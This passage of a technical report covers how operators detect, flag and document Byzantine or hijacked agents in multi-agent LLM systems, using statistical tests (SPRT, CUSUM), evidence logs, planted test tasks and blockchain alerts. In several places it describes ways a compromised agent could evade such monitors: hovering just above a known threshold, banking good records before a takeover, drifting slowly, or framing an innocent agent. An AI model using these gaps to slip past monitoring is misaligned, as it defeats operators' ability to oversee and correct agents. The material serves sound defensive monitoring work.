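Six failures in 20 tasks have a likelihood ratio of 4.2. With 99 honest agents for every Byzantine one, flagging at six failures is worthwhile only if missing a Byzantine agent does at least 24 times as much harm as flagging an honest one. That assumption may be reasonable if a flag only prompts someone to look at the records, but it is much harder to defend if a flag cuts off an agent's work.

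In one of Kallas's simulations, 46 of 100 sensors always lied, and the fusion centre scored each sensor over four rounds. When it removed nobody, about 27% of its final decisions were wrong. Removing sensors that matched the majority in fewer than two or three rounds lowered this to about 20%, but requiring a match in all four raised it back to 27%, no better than removing nobody. In *DART*, the most sensitive cut-off quarantined 13.2% of honest agents, while higher cut-offs quarantined no honest agents but took longer to catch the attackers.

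### More tasks and repeated checks

Waiting for more evidence lowers both error rates. Suppose the operator flags agents that have failed at least 30% of their tasks. After 10 tasks, the rule flags 7% of honest agents and its precision is 12%. After 20 tasks, precision is 47%. After 40, the rule catches 99.7% of Byzantine agents, flags about one honest agent in 2,600, and has a precision of 96%, but by then each Byzantine agent will have failed about 20 tasks. In this example, about 20 tasks is the lowest sensible minimum before comparing an agent with τ.

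Repeated checks increase an honest agent's chance of being flagged. If the operator applies the six-failure rule to 50 separate windows of 20 tasks, an honest agent passes all of them with probability 0.98875⁵⁰, or about 57%. The other 43%, about 430 honest agents, get at least one flag, so a permanent list of everyone ever flagged would be about 98% honest.

The remedy is to require more failures in each window before flagging an agent. A threshold of eight failures flags only about 2% of honest agents over 50 windows. It misses 13% of Byzantine agents in the first window, but because each window checks them again, 98% of all Byzantine agents have a flag by the end of the second, assuming they keep failing at the same rate.

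*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* reaches a related conclusion about hackers on computer systems. They are so rare among users that acting on every alarm is costly, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies", which set how long to wait before responding to an alarm.

### The sequential probability ratio test

A fixed window wastes time on easy cases. An agent that fails its first six tasks needs a flag at once, and one that succeeds at its first ten is probably fine. The *sequential probability ratio test*, or SPRT, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed, looks at the evidence after every task and stops as soon as there is enough. It works with the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that each new result simply adds to a running total:

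1. Start the total at 0.
2. After a failure, add ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61. After a success, add ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59.
3. Flag the agent if the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α). Clear it if the total falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). Otherwise, wait for the next task.

α is the share of honest agents the operator is willing to flag, and β is the share of Byzantine agents the operator is willing to miss. With α = 0.1% and β = 5%, the upper boundary is ln 950, or 6.86, and the lower boundary is −2.99. Five straight failures bring the total to 8.05, which flags the agent. Six straight successes bring it to −3.53, which clears the agent.

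If the assumed failure rates are right, the test keeps both error rates close to the chosen levels, and the precision in the example is about 90%. The test needs about 9 tasks on average to clear an honest agent and 14 to flag a Byzantine one. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs 26 tasks for every agent.

Kallas warns that the test can take a long time, or get stuck between the boundaries, when the observations are poor. In the example, this happens to an agent that fails about 27% of its tasks, because its gains and losses cancel out on average. An operator can set a maximum number of tasks and send undecided cases to a person.

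Passing the test clears an agent only for its past behavior. An agent that passes on Monday may be hijacked on Tuesday, so the operator has to restart the test after each pass. An honest agent would go through about 110 tests in 1,000 tasks. If each test had a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging it, the chance of at least one wrong flag would be about 10%.

Removing the lower boundary, so that the test never ends for a good agent, solves this problem but delays the detection of an agent that is compromised later. An honest agent then has at most a 1 in 950 chance of ever being flagged, however long it works. But 100 straight successes bring its total down to −59, and if an attacker then takes over the agent, the total reaches the upper boundary only after 41 straight failures.

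### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", fixes this by not letting an agent build up credit. It uses the same two increments but resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + increment).

The system flags an agent when its total reaches a limit b. Suppose b is 6.86 and a long-reliable agent, whose total is 0, succeeds once, fails twice, succeeds once and then fails three times. After each task, its total is 0, 1.61, 3.22, 2.63, 4.24, 5.85 and 7.46, so the system flags it after the last failure. If a hijacked agent fails every task, the system flags it after five failures, however good its record was. The Beta score took 101 failures to fall below 0.5 without decay, and seven with λ = 0.9.

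CUSUM limits how often it flags honest agents, but not the share of them it ever flags. Given enough time, every honest agent will be flagged. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives the rule b = |ln a|, where b is the limit and a is the tolerated number of false alarms per observation. A limit of 6.86 therefore guarantees an honest agent an average of at least 950 tasks before a false alarm. This guarantee is cautious, and the true average at the example's failure rates is nearly 6,000 tasks. With 990 honest agents, the operator would still see about one false alarm for every six tasks each agent completes.

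The average delay is roughly b divided by 0.51, the average increment of a Byzantine agent, or about 13 tasks. Raising b by 2.3 multiplies the guaranteed time between false alarms by ten but adds only four or five tasks to the delay, which is a very good tradeoff for a large population of agents.

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, reports that Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM's worst-case detection delay is close to the shortest possible when false alarms have to be very rare. The classical theory, as Xie and colleagues set it out, assumes that observations are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known.

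*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that a likelihood-ratio test can keep its error guarantee even when task outcomes are not independent. If the test has no lower boundary, the guarantee holds as long as an honest agent's chance of failing the next task never exceeds 10%, whatever has happened so far.

The assumed failure rates matter more. If an agent's failure rate doubles from 10% to 20%, its CUSUM score still falls by an average of 0.15 per task, so a CUSUM tuned to detect a 50% failure rate will detect the change only by chance. Operators who care about small declines need a second CUSUM tuned to a smaller change.

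A system can use these tests alongside the reputation score, with the Beta score choosing agents for work and a separate running total deciding which agents to flag.

### Confidence bounds and task difficulty

Operators who prefer to keep a single score can still account for the amount of evidence behind it, usually by comparing τ with an upper confidence bound instead of the score itself. With the Beta model, this bound can be the value that the agent's true success rate has a 95% chance of being below. An agent with one success and one failure has a score of 0.5 and a bound of 0.86. A second agent with 100 of each has the same score but a bound of 0.56. At a τ of 0.7, only the second agent gets a flag.

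An operator who switches to a bound also has to raise τ. If τ stays at 0.7, the rule flags an agent only after ten failures in 20 tasks, which catches only 59% of Byzantine agents. Raising τ to 0.85 brings the cutoff back to six failures. A minimum number of tasks is still necessary, because at 0.85 the rule flags an agent that fails two of its first five tasks, and 8% of honest agents fail at least that many.

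The increments should also depend on task difficulty. The honest agent in the earlier example does only hard jobs and fails 40% of them, the usual rate for honest agents on such jobs. Under the standard increments, its total grows by 0.29 per task on average, so CUSUM flags it after about 24 tasks. If Byzantine agents fail 70% of hard jobs, the right increments are ln(0.7/0.4) = 0.56 for a failure and ln(0.3/0.6) = −0.69 for a success. A failure on a hard job then counts about a third as much as one on an ordinary job, and the honest agent's total tends to fall. The operator needs to estimate the failure rate for each class of task, which is possible for common tasks but mostly guesswork for rare ones. *DART*'s main experiments avoided the problem by using equal shares of easy, medium and hard tasks in every 150-round period, which a real marketplace can't do.

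### Fixed and relative thresholds

A fixed τ sets the same standard every month, so agents' owners know what they have to meet. A relative threshold, such as flagging the lowest-scoring 1%, depends on the other agents' scores. In the example system, that rule flags ten agents each time. If none is Byzantine, all ten flags are wrong, and if 100 are Byzantine, the rule misses at least 90. Kallas describes a sensor-network defence with the same flaw, which always discards the report furthest from the average, even when no sensor is Byzantine.

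Fixed thresholds can raise false alarms when normal behaviour changes. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five LLM agents that learned changing facts from one another. They monitored the group with a control chart, a method from factory quality control that raises an alarm when a measurement moves too far from its average over a reference period. The chart repeatedly raised alarms when the reference period was fixed near the start, although the agents were only learning. Most of these false alarms disappeared when the reference period moved forward to cover the latest 200 steps.

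Once a lasting change is older than 200 steps, the moving reference period contains only the changed behaviour, and the chart treats it as normal. A gradual enough change may never stand out. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and detect every slow adversary. Their charts follow the whole group, so they don't identify the agent responsible. Giving each agent its own chart would help, but it would multiply the number of tests and therefore the false alarms.

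A fixed τ that the operator reviews on a schedule seems the better choice for flagging. The operator can use tasks with known answers to check whether honest agents still fail about 10% of the time, and change τ openly if they don't. A ranking is still useful for deciding which flagged agents to investigate first. The operator also has to calibrate τ for the models in use. In the *Sentinel Agents* tests, the same fixed thresholds gave very different results with two inspector models, and adjusting them for each model closed most of the gap.

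The threshold can also rise with the agent's reputation. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing economies of agents, allows an agent at the 90th percentile of reputation five temporary freezes before an emergency stop, and a newcomer three. Freezes that turn out to be mistaken don't count. These rules make it harder to shut down a good agent with false alarms, but they also give an attacker who hijacks a trusted agent more time.

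### Separate levels for flagging and clearing

With a single threshold, an agent whose score is near it can gain or lose its flag with every task. For example, if an agent has a long record, a forgetting factor λ of 0.9 and a score of 0.69, one success raises its score to 0.71, above a τ of 0.7. A Byzantine agent succeeds at half its tasks, so it would have a 50% chance of losing its flag on the next one. If the score had to rise above 0.8 to clear the flag, the agent would need seven successes in a row. An honest agent has a 48% chance of succeeding at its next seven tasks, and a Byzantine agent has a 0.8% chance. The SPRT already works this way, because its boundaries for flagging and clearing are far apart.

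*When Collaboration Becomes a Trigger* (2026) describes LATTE, a defence that screens agents' messages before other agents can read them. LATTE temporarily quarantines an agent after its first abnormal message, then releases it if the next message is normal or permanently excludes it if that message is also abnormal. One unlucky reading therefore can't get an honest agent expelled. However, two abnormal readings in a row are weak evidence for permanent exclusion when the readings are task results, because an honest agent in the example fails two particular consecutive tasks 1% of the time.

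### Publishing the threshold

Publishing the threshold τ lets an agent's owner check that a flag followed the rules and lets other users judge how much a flag means. But it also lets a Byzantine agent aim to keep its score just above τ. *DART* did not test attackers who know the threshold, so its results are little evidence of how serious this risk is.

Keeping τ secret may not be possible, because BlockA2A stores scores and publishes flags on the blockchain. In the example, anyone could see that agents with a score of 0.68 are flagged and those with 0.73 aren't, so τ must lie between those scores. Keeping it secret would require hiding the scores too, which would defeat much of the purpose of a shared record.

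A test can also remain useful when everyone knows how it works. In one of Singh's experiments, a monitor cut security violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 tasks even though an adversary could see its rule and running total. On balance, it makes more sense to publish τ and keep secret which tasks are tests with known answers, because an agent that can't tell a test from a real job has to behave well on both.

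### Honest agents that share a model

All the calculations so far assume that agents fail independently. But many agents run on the same few models and share their weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, those from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

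*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger effect. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Because the models often made the same mistakes, a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

Shared weaknesses can produce many false positives at once. Suppose 300 of the 990 honest agents use the same model, which always fails on a certain date format. Normally 10% of tasks contain that format, so these agents fail 10% of the time, like the rest. At the end of the quarter the share rises to 30%, and these agents now average six failures in 20 tasks. The six-failure rule flags 58% of them, or about 175 agents, although the agents haven't changed, and precision falls from 47% to 5%. The SPRT and CUSUM would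 also produce these false positives, because each agent's chance of failing a task is now well above 10%.

The simplest safeguard is to record each agent's model and version and look for clusters before publishing any flags. If 175 flags arrive in one week and nearly all involve the same model, investigating the model is more useful than investigating each agent separately. Comparing each agent with others that use the same model on similar tasks would also remove most of these false positives. But it would hide a fault or compromise that affects the whole model, so the operator should also compare the models with one another.

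When a language model grades the agents, it can also miss failures by agents that run on the same model. Kim and colleagues found that judge models overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Two agents with the same true failure rate can therefore receive scores on opposite sides of τ. Checking each judge on tasks with known answers, separately for each model it grades, would show how large this bias is.

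## Collecting evidence for a flag

A reputation score summarises many tasks, so it can't show what an agent did in any one of them. In the example system, a Beta score of 0.68 after 20 tasks means that someone recorded six failures against the agent. The score doesn't show which tasks failed, who checked them, or whether another agent had supplied bad data. Evidence shows that the agent signed a particular output for a particular task, and that the output fails a specific check.

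Attaching the 20 task records to the flag doesn't by itself make the flag more likely to be right, because the score already counts the six failures in them. An investigator has to learn something new, for example that two of the failures belong to a different agent, or that the flagged agent also fails additional tasks.

### Grades of evidence

Outsiders who read a flag may have no reason to trust whoever raised it, so it is practical to grade evidence by how much they would have to take on trust.

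| Grade | Example | What an outsider still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of misbehaviour | Two contradictory statements signed with the agent's key | That nobody else had the key |
| Result that anyone can re-run | Signed code that fails a published set of tests | That the tests fit the task |
| Attested log | A signed record that the agent called a payment tool at 14:02 | That the log is complete and its inputs were true |
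| Opinion | A client's rating, or a language model's verdict | The judge's honesty and competence |

The grade measures how easily others can check the evidence, not how serious the act was. A signed contradiction is easy to check but may be a trivial slip, while a client's unsupported complaint may describe a real theft. But an operator who wants strangers to act on a flag should start with the evidence those strangers can check.

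### PeerReview

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, showed how to produce the top grade of evidence routinely. They designed PeerReview for networks whose computers, or nodes, belong to different owners. It works in five steps:

1. Each node logs every message it sends or receives. Entry k has the hash hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ)), where H is the hash function, s is a sequence number, t is the type of entry, c is its content and ‖ joins the parts together. Because each hash includes the one before it, changing an old entry changes every later hash.
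2. With each message, the sender includes a signed statement of its latest hash, called an authenticator. The receiver's acknowledgement carries one too, so each side can prove that the other logged the message.
3. Nodes pass these authenticators to the sender's *witnesses*, a small group of other nodes assigned to watch it. The witnesses ask for the log entries between two authenticators. A node that keeps one log for its dealings with A and another for C can't produce a single chain that fits both.
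4. Each witness starts a clean copy of the node's software, feeds it the logged inputs and compares the outputs with the logged ones. The software is deterministic, so any difference is a fault.
5. Other nodes fetch the evidence from the witnesses and repeat the check themselves.

PeerReview marks a node as *exposed* when another node holds proof of its misbehaviour, and as *suspected* when it fails to answer a request or acknowledge a message, which a slow network can also cause. A suspected node clears itself by answering. The design guarantees that no correct node is ever exposed or stays suspected forever. The drawback, as *Accountability and Reconfiguration* (2021) points out, is that some Byzantine nodes may stay suspected forever without being proven guilty.

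A flag based on a reputation score belongs in the "suspected" category, however low the score. BlockA2A's single "suspicious" status would also cover an agent caught signing contradictory statements, so readers of its alerts couldn't tell the two cases apart. Adding an "exposed" status for agents caught this way would be a simple fix.

Haeberlen and colleagues contrast PeerReview with reputation systems such as EigenTrust. Those systems typically detect only nodes that misbehave repeatedly, and a coalition can use them against a correct node. PeerReview needs only one detectable offence. In *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel also describe using proof to settle disputes in which two nodes accuse each other.

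The main overhead is repeated computation. With 10 Byzantine agents among 1,000, guaranteed detection takes ten witnesses per agent. Three randomly chosen witnesses per agent are nearly as good, because the chance that even one agent has only Byzantine witnesses is about 0.1%. But three witnesses that replay everything still quadruple the total computation. A flagging system could keep logs for every agent but replay only those of agents whose score falls below τ. *TNIC* (2025) reduces the number of messages instead, by using a trusted network card to attest each log entry.

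PeerReview also has limits that more witnesses can't remove. If a weather station reports a light breeze as a gale, its log records the false reading, and replaying the log won't reveal the error. Replay detects only departures from the specified protocol, so if a storage network lets members offer no space, it won't catch those who freeload this way. Language-model agents often work from a paragraph of plain English instructions, which leaves far more room for such behaviour.

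### Slashing: evidence that proves the offence

The blockchain Ethereum uses proofs of misbehaviour on a large scale. Its validators, computers that propose and vote on blocks, put down a deposit, and the network "slashes" them, taking part of the deposit and removing them, if they sign contradictory messages. One such offence is proposing two different blocks for the same slot. The others concern votes, each of which names a source checkpoint and a later target checkpoint. eth2book's *Part 3*, from Benjamin Edgington's online book about Ethereum, gives the exact test for two votes by the same validator:

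- *Double vote*: the votes differ but have the same target.
- *Surround vote*: one vote's source is earlier and its target later than the other's. A vote from checkpoint 3 to checkpoint 8 surrounds a vote from 4 to 7.

The software also checks the signatures against the validator's public key. The reporter's identity and motives don't matter, because the two signed messages are all the evidence needed. Whoever proposes the block containing the report earns a reward.

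Even this evidence doesn't establish why the validator did it. According to eth2book's *Part 2*, almost every slashing so far happened, as far as anyone can determine, because an operator ran the same keys on two machines, perhaps to avoid downtime. The one exception it mentions was an attack on a relay, a service that passes blocks to validators. Ethereum's guide, *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, however, describes slashable acts as very hard to commit by accident and a sign of malicious intent. The careless operators were still Byzantine in the wide sense, since they broke the agreed rules, but an alert calling them attackers would have been wrong.

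Designers of agent systems can make this kind of proof possible in more cases. If every agent signs its results together with a task number and a milestone number, two different results signed by the same agent for the same milestone prove that it contradicted itself. A signed payment that exceeds a signed spending limit is also proof. *Threshold Logical Clocks for Asynchronous Distributed Coordination and Consensus* (2019) extends the idea to any signed log entry that breaks the protocol, given the node's documented history. However, most complaints about language-model agents are about poor work, which rarely contradicts anything the agent has signed.

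### What a hash mismatch shows

Algorithm 2 in BlockA2A detects altered data. Its inputs are the received data, the sender's DID and the hash on the blockchain. It hashes the received data and compares the two hashes. If they differ, it creates off-chain evidence of "prompt tampering", halts the task and writes an alert to the blockchain.

A digest mismatch shows that the data differs from what someone registered, but not who is responsible. The sender may have sent the wrong file, an intermediary may have altered it, or the receiver may have swapped it to blame the sender. A mismatch can also occur without tampering, since a program that converts line endings changes the digest without changing the text's wording. The algorithm takes the sender's DID as an input, so a careless implementation could easily name the sender as the culprit.

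A signature on the data helps identify who is responsible for an altered file. If the file carries the sender's valid signature, someone with the sender's key signed that version. Without a valid signature, the file is not evidence against the sender. Zou and colleagues already have agents sign their messages in a separate protocol, but Algorithm 2 doesn't check those signatures. Adding a signature check would turn a report of damage into evidence about a particular agent.

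### Replaying an agent whose output varies

PeerReview's replay depends on software that gives the same output every time. To get this from a language model, *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), an audit system for groups of agents and robots, requires the operator to fix the model's weights, random seeds and tool versions, then run requests one at a time on an otherwise idle server. Running several at once changes how the arithmetic rounds, which is enough to change the output. Agents that use a commercial model over the internet can't meet these conditions. For them, Audita repeats the run many times and reports a confidence interval and a measure of how closely the replays follow the original.

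A few replays give only weak evidence against an agent. Suppose an agent gave a dangerous answer, and 20 replays of the same input on a clean copy all give a safe one. With 95% confidence, this rules out only error rates above 14%, so the agent could still be honest and err 10% of the time. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 safe replays. If the clean copy keeps repeating the dangerous answer, the cause is more likely a weakness in the declared software than a hijacking.

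It is usually better to re-run the check on an agent's output than to re-run the agent. Once an agent has signed a piece of code, the code is fixed, and anyone can run the tests on it. This also works for sums, database queries, citations and anything else with a mechanical test, but not for a misleading summary, where the evidence is still someone's opinion.

### Agents misled by other agents

An agent can do exactly what it agreed to and still deliver a wrong result if another agent gave it a wrong price. In Audita, every message is signed and lists the earlier messages it relies on, so an investigator can trace the wrong price back to its source. An agent that only passed the error along is labelled a *conduit*.

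Tracing causes isn't enough, though, because an attacker can make an innocent agent one of them. Du and Chen describe an insider that sends a harmful command only when a particular innocent agent has sent a message, and cites that message. The harm wouldn't have happened without the message, so the innocent agent is a cause. Audita therefore blames an agent only if it also broke a registered duty, such as a duty to combine other agents' answers by a stated rule. It judges this from the agent's own signed messages and the inputs the agent acted on. Du and Chen prove that, if no keys are stolen, an agent that follows its duties can't be found culpable, whatever the others do.

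An agent can follow every duty, reason consistently and still get the answer wrong. Du and Chen prove that when such honest errors exist, no standard based only on the record can clear all dutiful agents and also catch every harmful wrong answer. A reputation score includes honest errors, so it can reveal an agent that makes too many of them. This is a good reason to keep both the score and the record-based standard.

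Gaps in the log make evidence harder to collect. Audita sorts entries into certified, suspect and missing, and reports each agent's responsibility as a range that widens when entries are missing. Deleting an incriminating entry therefore leaves a visible gap attributed to the entry's author. But no audit of messages can detect influence outside the recorded channel, such as through a file that two agents both edited.

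### Research on attributing failures

Most failures leave no proof, so investigators have to read the transcript and decide who was responsible. This is hard partly because a language-model agent can fail silently, whereas a conventional program would raise an error at the point of failure (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026).

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for the problem. It contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems, on questions that required work such as web browsing and file handling. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step, or nearly half an hour per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and sometimes disagreed before settling on an answer. Language models then attempted the same job by reading the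 whole transcript at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly halving it and choosing the half that contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

The newer models in Zheng's tests did much better, correctly identifying the agent up to 82% of the time and the step up to 52%. Zheng and colleagues caution that the agent measure is easier to score well on, because a model gets credit for naming the right agent even when it picks the wrong step. The step matters more in an evidence package because it identifies the act.

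Better methods have improved results by a few percentage points. A method that Liao and colleagues published in October 2026 starts from the step where the failure became visible, traces back through the information that fed into it, and marks where errors entered, spread or were corrected. It then picks out at most four candidate steps and uses a model to estimate whether fixing each one would have rescued the run, but does not test this by re-running the task with the step fixed. The method beat the previous best step-level results by 3.5 and 4.4 percentage points on the two parts of Who&When. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) attributes some of the models' errors to noisy, repetitive logs. Its lightweight method generates no text, and it located failing steps more accurately than the language-model methods in its comparison while taking 79% less time than the fastest of them.

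Who&When is small, and *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) notes that its decisive errors tend to come early, so a method could score well by guessing early steps. A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 failures. *ReCast* (2026) says the benchmark's creators injected one error into each successful run and kept the runs that then failed, so the cause of each failure is known rather than judged. However, injected errors may not resemble natural ones, and *DeFA* (2026) reports that even in this benchmark some cases have several acceptable answers.

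Most failures may be the fault of more than one agent. In Audita's main experiment, a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier worked on school mathematics problems. Between 95% and 98% of the failures had two causes, a solver that made the error and an aggregator that should have stopped it. A benchmark that accepts only one agent as the cause would miss the other.

These benchmarks also start from runs that have already failed, so they give little information about false accusations. *CatchBench* (2026) points out this limit for Who&When Pro. Du and Chen tested for false accusations with 300 simulated accidents for which no agent was responsible. The judge, an older open model called Qwen2.5-72B, named a culprit every time, although the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. Current models may make fewer false accusations. Failures that no agent caused do occur in practice. *Tracing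 Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failed runs and found that the agent's behaviour hadn't caused 12 of them.

A model's verdict is therefore an opinion, the lowest grade of evidence, even when it comes with a detailed explanation. If a flag is based on six failures, and each attribution has an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is only 26%. An operator should test the model on cases with known causes, including some with no culprit, and publish its error rate with the verdict.

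### Planted test tasks

An operator can avoid the attribution problem by testing the agent alone on a task with clean inputs and a known answer. To let outsiders check the result, the operator can put the task, the answer and a long random number in a file and publish the file's hash before the test. Releasing the file afterwards shows that nobody changed the answer to suit the accusation. The random number prevents the agent from checking guesses at the answer against the hash.

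Planted tasks are most useful after a flag. In the example system, the six-failure rule flags about 11 honest agents and 10 Byzantine ones. If the operator then gives each flagged agent 20 planted tasks and keeps the flag only on those that fail six or more, nearly all the Byzantine agents stay flagged, but only about one in 90 of the flagged honest agents does. Precision rises from 47% to about 99%. The planted tasks have to be of ordinary difficulty, since an agent that was flagged because it takes hard jobs would fail hard planted tasks too. Random planting is slower, because if one task in 20 is a test, an agent has to do 400 tasks to produce 20 test results.

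*SwarmScore V2 Canary* (Stone, 2026), a draft standard from SwarmSync.AI, specifies covert tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests. Each test runs in a separate session that no customer pays for, after three to five turns of realistic conversation. Pattern matching decides the clear cases, expected to be about 80%, and at least three language models vote on the rest. An agent's owner can appeal to a human expert within seven days. Every month the operator retires the most-used tenth of the prompts and adds 10 to 15 new ones, so that agents can't memorise them. Every result must include the version of the test library, so that readers can tell which attacks the agent faced.

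The draft expired in September 2026 and reports no results, so it is unknown whether its scores predict real incidents. It also never publishes its prompts or the names of its judging models. This protects the tests, but outsiders have to take the result on trust. A reasonable compromise would be to release the prompts an agent failed and retire them at the same time.

A package should include the numbers behind a score so that anyone can quickly find errors like the one in the draft. The draft's formula divides the points an agent earned by the most it could have earned, with severe tests counting for more. In the worked example, an agent earns 9.0 points on 12 tests. The listed weights give a maximum of 10.1 points and a score of 89, but Stone divides by the number of tests and gets 75.

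### The evidence package

The package collects all of this in a form that a stranger can check. In the invented example below, an agent reads suppliers' invoices and reports the total in euros.

| Field | What it should contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and software version | The agent's DID, its release, its model and the date of the last change | did:example:7c41, release 3.2, in use since 28 October 2026, with the model's name and version |
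| Score, formula and threshold | All the numbers needed to recompute the score | 14 successes and 6 failures; (14 + 1)/(20 + 2) = 0.68; τ = 0.70; minimum 20 tasks; no decay |
| Task records | Every task in the period, what the agent had agreed to do, and the result | 20 invoices, 2 to 9 November; failures on tasks 4, 7, 9, 12, 15 and 19; the agreement tells the agent to use the exchange rate it receives |
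| Signed messages | The agent's signed outputs and the signed inputs it relied on | Six signed reports, plus the invoices and exchange rates sent to the agent |
| Hashes | A digest of every file, and the place where an earlier copy of the digest is on record | Six digests from the task ledger, all matching; the digest of the planted test, published on 1 November |
| Evaluator | Who or what judged each result, and how reliable it is | Tasks 4, 7, 9 and 12: a program that compares totals with purchase orders. Task 15: a model judge that was right on 41 of 50 test cases. Task 19: a planted invoice for €4,180, reported as €4,810 |
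| Exculpatory records | Anything that favours the agent, including gaps in the log | 14 correct totals; on tasks 7 and 9, the exchange rate was already wrong when it arrived; 20 minutes of log missing on 6 November |
| Instructions for checking | Steps that an outsider can follow without the accuser's help | Verify the signatures, recompute the digests, run the comparison program, recompute the score |
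| The agent's reply | The owner's answer to each failure, or the date of the request if there is none | Accepts tasks 4, 12 and 19; disputes 15; attributes 7 and 9 to the agent that supplied the exchange rate |

The task records have to cover the whole period, because an accuser who chooses which records to include can make almost any agent look bad. Six failures in 20 tasks are suspicious, but if the full record shows only those six in 200 tasks, the agent fails less often than the average honest agent. The software version matters because the owner may have fixed the fault since.

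Whether a failure counts against an agent can depend on what the agent agreed to do. Du and Chen found that changing only the standard of duty, and not the facts, reversed 69.8% of their verdicts on culpability. In the example, the invoice agent had agreed to use the exchange rate it received, so tasks 7 and 9 shouldn't count against it. That leaves 14 successes and four failures, which gives a score of 15/20, or 0.75, above τ. The operator should withdraw the flag and look at the agent that supplied the exchange rate. If the agreement had required the invoice agent to check the rate against a published source, both failures would count and the flag would stand.

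## Publishing the alert on a blockchain

BlockA2A sends its evidence only to the security team, so other readers of an alert learn little more than that someone suspects the agent. If they see the evidence later, they can't tell whether the accuser has changed it since the alert. Adding a hash of the evidence package to the alert lets them check, and takes only 32 bytes.

### What goes on the chain

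An alert should be short, because public blockchains charge for space and nobody can delete what is on them. The example below continues the invented case of the invoice agent.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Alert number | 118 | Lets later records refer to this one |
| Agent | did:example:7c41, release 3.2 | Separates the flagged software from later releases |
| Status | Suspected | Keeps a low score distinct from proof of misbehaviour |
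| Reason code | 1 (score below threshold) | Lets programs act on the alert |
| Score | 14 successes, 6 failures, 0.68; τ = 0.70; scoring rule version 2.1 | Lets readers recompute the score |
| Issuer and time | did:example:5a02; 10 November 2026, 09:30 UTC | Shows who is answerable, and since when |
| Evidence | Hash 9f3c…e21a (shortened) and a link | Ties the alert to one exact package |
| Expiry | 10 December 2026 | Stops an old suspicion from counting forever |

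The version of the scoring rule matters because the same record can pass under one version and fail under another. If the rule used ten imaginary observations instead of two, with a starting score of 0.9, the invoice agent would score 23/30, or 0.77, and would not be flagged. A fixed list of reason codes prevents anyone from writing an insult or a client's name into a permanent record.

The package stays off the chain because it is large and contains clients' invoices. A single hash is still enough to check each file separately. The operator hashes each of the 20 task records, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left, forming a *Merkle tree*. An investigator can then reveal one record with at most five hashes from the tree, and anyone can confirm that the record belongs to the package without seeing the other 19.

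A smart contract can publish an alert by emitting an *event* or by writing to its own *storage*. An event is an entry in the blockchain's log that people and monitoring programs can read but other smart contracts can't. Storage can be read by all of them. Events are cheaper and are enough for a security team, but if a payment contract must refuse flagged agents automatically, the agent's status has to be in storage. On a public chain, anyone can read both, even stored values that the contract's code labels "private". A members-only blockchain restricts who can read alerts, but outsiders then have to rely on a member to tell them what it contains.

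Most people find events by searching an index, a database of events that a company has copied from the chain, instead of reading the chain directly. An index can be out of date. Quicknode runs an explorer for agent registries, and its live *Indexer status* page has shown its index of the Abstract network about 15 million blocks behind the newest block. A search of that index would have missed any alert in those blocks, so a program that checks for flags should also check how recent its index is.

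If the off-chain evidence file disappears, it can't be recovered from its hash, and readers can't check the accusation. IPFS finds each file by an address that also works as a hash of its contents, but a file can still disappear if nobody chooses to store it. A sensible rule is that a flag lapses if its evidence file stays unavailable for, say, a week. This would give a Byzantine agent's owner a reason to attack the file store, so several parties should hold copies. The owner can safely be one of them, because any change to the file would change its hash.

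### The ERC-8004 registries

An operator doesn't have to write a contract from scratch. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard set of three registries for agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* dates their deployment on Ethereum to 29 January 2026. The standard was still a draft in July 2026, according to 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company that has deployed two of the registries on its own network.

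The *Identity Registry* gives each agent a number and a link to a registration file, which can list the agent's DIDs. The number is a token that its owner can sell, and the buyer also acquires the agent's record, including any flags or good ratings.

The *Reputation Registry* holds feedback. In a revised text of the Ethereum proposal, a client calls the function giveFeedback with the agent's number, a score from 0 to 100 and, optionally, two tags and a link to a file with its hash. The agent must first sign an authorisation for that client, which it is expected to do when it accepts the task. A Byzantine agent could withhold this signature from a client that seemed likely to complain.

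HODL FM, a crypto news site, reports that the contracts' designers replaced the fixed score before launch with a number that can be negative or have decimals. According to Quicknode (2026), the live function also has no argument for the agent's authorisation. This makes it harder for an agent to block complaints, but also makes false ones easier to file.

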